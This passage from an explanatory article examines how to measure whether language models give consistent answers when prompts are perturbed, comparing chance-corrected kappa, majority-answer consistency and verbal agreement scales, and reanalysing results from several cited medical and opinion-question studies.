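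Their 12 tests include ten with yes-or-no answers, one with four options and one with five, and they set chance at 1/2, 1/4 and 1/5. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.47 on the four-option test and on one of the yes-or-no tests. The raw agreement behind these equal scores was about 60% on the first and 74% on the second. (Both scores have standard errors of about 0.2, so the match may be a coincidence.)

The two baselines give different results when a model chooses one option more often than the others. Suppose a model chooses one of four options 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time, both before and after perturbation, and its raw agreement is 80%.

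Equal guessing: (0.80 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.73

The model's own label shares: expected agreement = 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52, and kappa = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58

The lower value is more convincing if the options are exam answers and the correct answers are spread evenly over A, B, C and D. A model that chooses A 70% of the time then has a bias unrelated to the questions, which would produce many matching answers by itself. The case for the lower value is less clear if 70% of the texts really belong to one class, since the model may be correct to use that label so often.

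The equal-guessing baseline doesn't correct for a model's tendency to favor one answer. In all ten of Mancoridis and Hitzig's yes-or-no tests, "yes" is the consistent answer, so a model that always said "yes" would get a perfect score. They acknowledge that their tests don't yet separate a tendency to say "yes" from real consistency.

Cohen's kappa would not help here. The first "rater" in these tests always gives the same label, because the model produced each item to meet the criterion. Kappa is therefore 0 for any model that ever answers "no". A better control would be to ask the same questions about items that don't meet the criterion and check how often the model answers "yes".

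Mancoridis and Hitzig average the 12 corrected scores for each model and medical concept. They find that models with higher averages also repeat more of the medical mistakes in a clinician-validated set. This association became much weaker when they left out the test of whether a model recognizes an incomplete explanation. Scores on that test differed a lot between models, so it strongly influenced the average. The correction gives every test the same zero and maximum, but it doesn't equalize the spread of their scores.

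### The share of prompts with the most common answer

Researchers who try many versions of a prompt often count how many give the most common answer:

majority-answer consistency = prompts that give the most common answer / all prompts

If five prompts produce the answers A, B, B, B and A, the score is 3/5, or 0.60. The measure is easy to understand, but random answers get high scores because any set of answers has a most common one, even if only by chance. The table gives the average score of a model that picks an option at random for every prompt.

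| Number of prompts | Two options | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.42 |

A score of 0.69 over five prompts is no better than chance with two answer options, but well above chance with four. A type of perturbation with only two versions would also look more harmless than one with ten, because the score depends on the number of prompts.

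Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, applied the measure to five small models that answered 200 questions from each of three medical datasets, with five styles of prompt. Two datasets, MedQA and MedMCQA, have options A to D, and PubMedQA has yes, no and maybe. Llama 3.2 scored 0.776 on MedQA and 0.807 on PubMedQA, but these scores are not directly comparable because random answers would score lower on MedQA, which has more options. Corrected in the same way as kappa, using the random averages for four and three options, the scores become 0.56 and 0.57.

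The study gives 0.2 as the score for maximum inconsistency, which would mean that all five prompts produced different answers. With three or four options, at least two of five valid answers must match, so the lowest possible score is 0.4. A score of 0.2 is possible on the four-option datasets only if an invalid response counts as a fifth answer. The study reports that it kept invalid responses under the label UNKNOWN.

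One of its results doesn't fit that rule. Meditron-7B, which was trained on medical texts but not to follow instructions, gave invalid responses 99% of the time on PubMedQA. If UNKNOWN counted as an answer, Meditron's consistency would be close to 1, but the study reports 0.010. That figure fits a rule in which invalid responses never count as matching. Only 10 of the model's 1,000 responses were valid. If they came from ten different questions, each of those questions would score 0.2 and the rest 0, for an average of exactly 0.010.

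If the study used this second rule throughout, it also changes the meaning of Meditron's score of 0.761 on MedQA. With 22.8% of responses invalid, the highest possible score would be 0.772, so nearly all of the model's valid answers matched. Gemma 2, the most consistent model in the study, scored 0.888 out of a possible 0.979. Meditron's valid answers would therefore have been more consistent than Gemma's, and its lower score would come from the format of its responses. (Neither model was good at the task. Gemma 2 gave the same answer to all five prompts on 127 MedQA questions, and 77 of those answers were wrong.)

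In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) used majority-answer consistency to compare questions that have a correct answer with questions about opinions and values. They tested four model families on three datasets for each kind of question.

| Change to the prompt | Questions with a correct answer | Opinion questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 | 0.157 |
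| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 | 0.130 |
| Option labels (such as 1 for A) | 0.827 | 0.771 | 0.057 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 | 0.050 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 | 0.021 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.015 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 | 0.005 |
| Average | 0.849 | 0.787 | 0.062 |

The size of the overall gap depends on which perturbations are tested. The averages give equal weight to all seven rows, and the first two account for about two thirds of the difference. If Kamal and colleagues had tested only the last four types of perturbation, the gap would have been 2.3 points instead of 6.2. They draw a similar conclusion from their statistical tests and recommend reporting robustness separately for each combination of model, dataset and perturbation type.

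The number of answer options could also contribute to the gap. Opinion surveys use answer scales of different lengths, and random answers would score lower on a longer scale.

The low scores for option order need an explanation other than random guessing. If a test moves each of four options through every position equally often, a model that always picks the first position will choose each option a quarter of the time. Its consistency is 0.25, which is lower than random answers would average. A score of 0.328 could therefore come from models that mostly chose by position. Alternatively, the scoring may have compared letters instead of the options they stood for. Kamal and colleagues describe converting substituted labels back to the original options, but don't explicitly say they did this after reordering. Without that step, a model that kept choosing the same option would look inconsistent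 because the option's letter changed.

The share of answer pairs that match is a better starting point for comparing tests with different numbers of prompts. For the answers A, B, B, B and A, 4 of the 10 pairs match. If answers are random and two options are equally likely, pairs match 50% of the time, whether there are two prompts or ten. Fleiss' kappa starts from this share and corrects for how often each label occurs.

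### Differences that no coefficient corrects

Even with a perfect correction for chance, the strength of the perturbation would still differ between tasks. One typo affects 20% of the words in a five-word question, but only 0.5% of the words in a 200-word review. Editing 5% of the words instead would put ten typos in the review. Neither a fixed number of typos nor a fixed percentage of edited words makes two tasks equally hard. A long review may state its verdict several times, so a model can still classify it correctly when a few words are damaged, while the answer to a short question can depend on a single word.

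The same type of edit can also affect tasks differently. Replacing "boring" with a synonym rarely changes the sentiment of a review, but replacing a medical term with a synonym may change which disease the text refers to. If edits change the meaning more often in one task, the model will look less robust there, even if it handles both kinds of text equally well.

Tasks also contain different numbers of borderline items, which produce most of the flips. Suppose a perturbation flips half of a model's borderline answers and none of the others:

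| Borderline answers | Flip rate | Kappa with two equally used labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.90 |
| 40% | 20% | 0.60 |

The typos affect a borderline answer equally in both tasks, but kappa is much lower in the second. An experimenter who can see the model's probabilities could compare only items with a similar gap between the top two answers. This would help, although a gap of ten percentage points may not mean the same thing in a sentiment task as in an exam.

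Accuracy-based measures have similar problems. PDR adjusts for the original accuracy but not for chance accuracy. A fall from 80% to 65% gives a PDR of 18.75% regardless of the number of answer options, but the model loses half of its advantage over guessing when there are two options and 27% when there are four. Negative flip impact, which divides newly wrong answers by all errors after the change, adjusts for the error rate but not for the strength of the edits.

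### Words for values of kappa

Researchers often use a verbal scale instead of working out what a kappa value means in a particular task. J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch published the most popular one in 1977. The table shows the scale's bands, from the CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/kappa/magnitude* page, and the highest flip rate each band allows when a model uses its labels equally often.

| Kappa | Description | Highest flip rate, two labels | Highest flip rate, four labels |
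|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect | 9.5% | 14% |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial | 19.5% | 29% |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | 29.5% | 44% |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | 39.5% | 59% |
| 0.01 to 0.20 | Slight | 49.5% | 74% |

Landis and Koch called their scale an arbitrary benchmark for the example in their paper, as the systematic review *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging* points out. Most of the studies in the review that use kappa rely on the scale anyway. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* lists competing scales by Altman and Fleiss. *Not All the Same* adds that any scale would have to account for the highest kappa that the label shares allow.

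*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* gives three reasons to avoid labels such as "moderate" and "fair". First, what counts as good agreement depends on the purpose, so 0.70 may be acceptable for measuring recreational runners' heart rates but not for medical use. Second, researchers apply the scale to coefficients other than the one it was made for, which can change the description of the same data. Third, a single word doesn't show the uncertainty of the estimate. Model B's kappa of 0.44 is "moderate", but its 95% interval of 0.38 to 0.50 extends into the "fair" band.

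In the examples above, the description changes easily with the number of labels and the choice of baseline. With 80% raw agreement and equally used labels, kappa is "moderate" for two labels and "substantial" for three. For the four-option model that prefers one answer, chance-corrected agreement is "substantial" with the equal-guessing baseline and "moderate" with a baseline based on the model's own label shares.

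The scale is also too generous for many perturbation tests. Landis and Koch were writing about agreement between human observers, who can reasonably disagree about a difficult case. A perturbation test compares a model with itself on texts that should have the same answer. If typos change 9% of a model's sentiment labels, few users would call the result "almost perfect". *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* describes agreement between repeated runs of the same GPT model as "moderate to substantial", with average Fleiss' kappas from 0.52 to 0.78. The texts in that test were identical, so any value below 1 reflects the model's randomness.

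*Min-Mid-Max Scaling, Limits of Agreement, and Agreement Score* (2020) quotes an earlier conclusion that "no one value of kappa can be regarded as universally acceptable". A team can set a threshold for its own task by deciding how many changed answers it would tolerate. If the task has two labels that are used equally often and the team tolerates changes in at most 2% of answers, kappa must be at least 0.96, which Model A just reaches.

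### Comparing models within one task

Comparisons are more reliable when models answer the same questions with the same edits, because text length, the number of options and any faulty edits are then the same for all of them. Models A and B classify the same 1,000 reviews and have the same label shares, so the difference between their kappas of 0.96 and 0.44 must come from how they respond to the typos. If two models have very different label shares, their kappas can differ for that reason alone, so the experimenter should also compare their flip rates and their agreement on each label.

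The number of borderline answers can also differ between models, but within a single task this difference is part of what the experimenter wants to measure. A model whose answers to many of the questions are borderline will give less stable answers to users who ask them.

An experimenter can then check whether the models rank in the same order on another task, which doesn't require a common scale. In Hariprasad's study, Gemma 2 had the highest consistency on all three datasets. Phi-3 Mini had the lowest on both exam datasets but came second on PubMedQA, with 0.830 against Gemma's 0.845. But none of the differences that Hariprasad tested between the four instruction-trained models on PubMedQA was statistically significant, so Phi-3 Mini's higher rank there may be due to chance.
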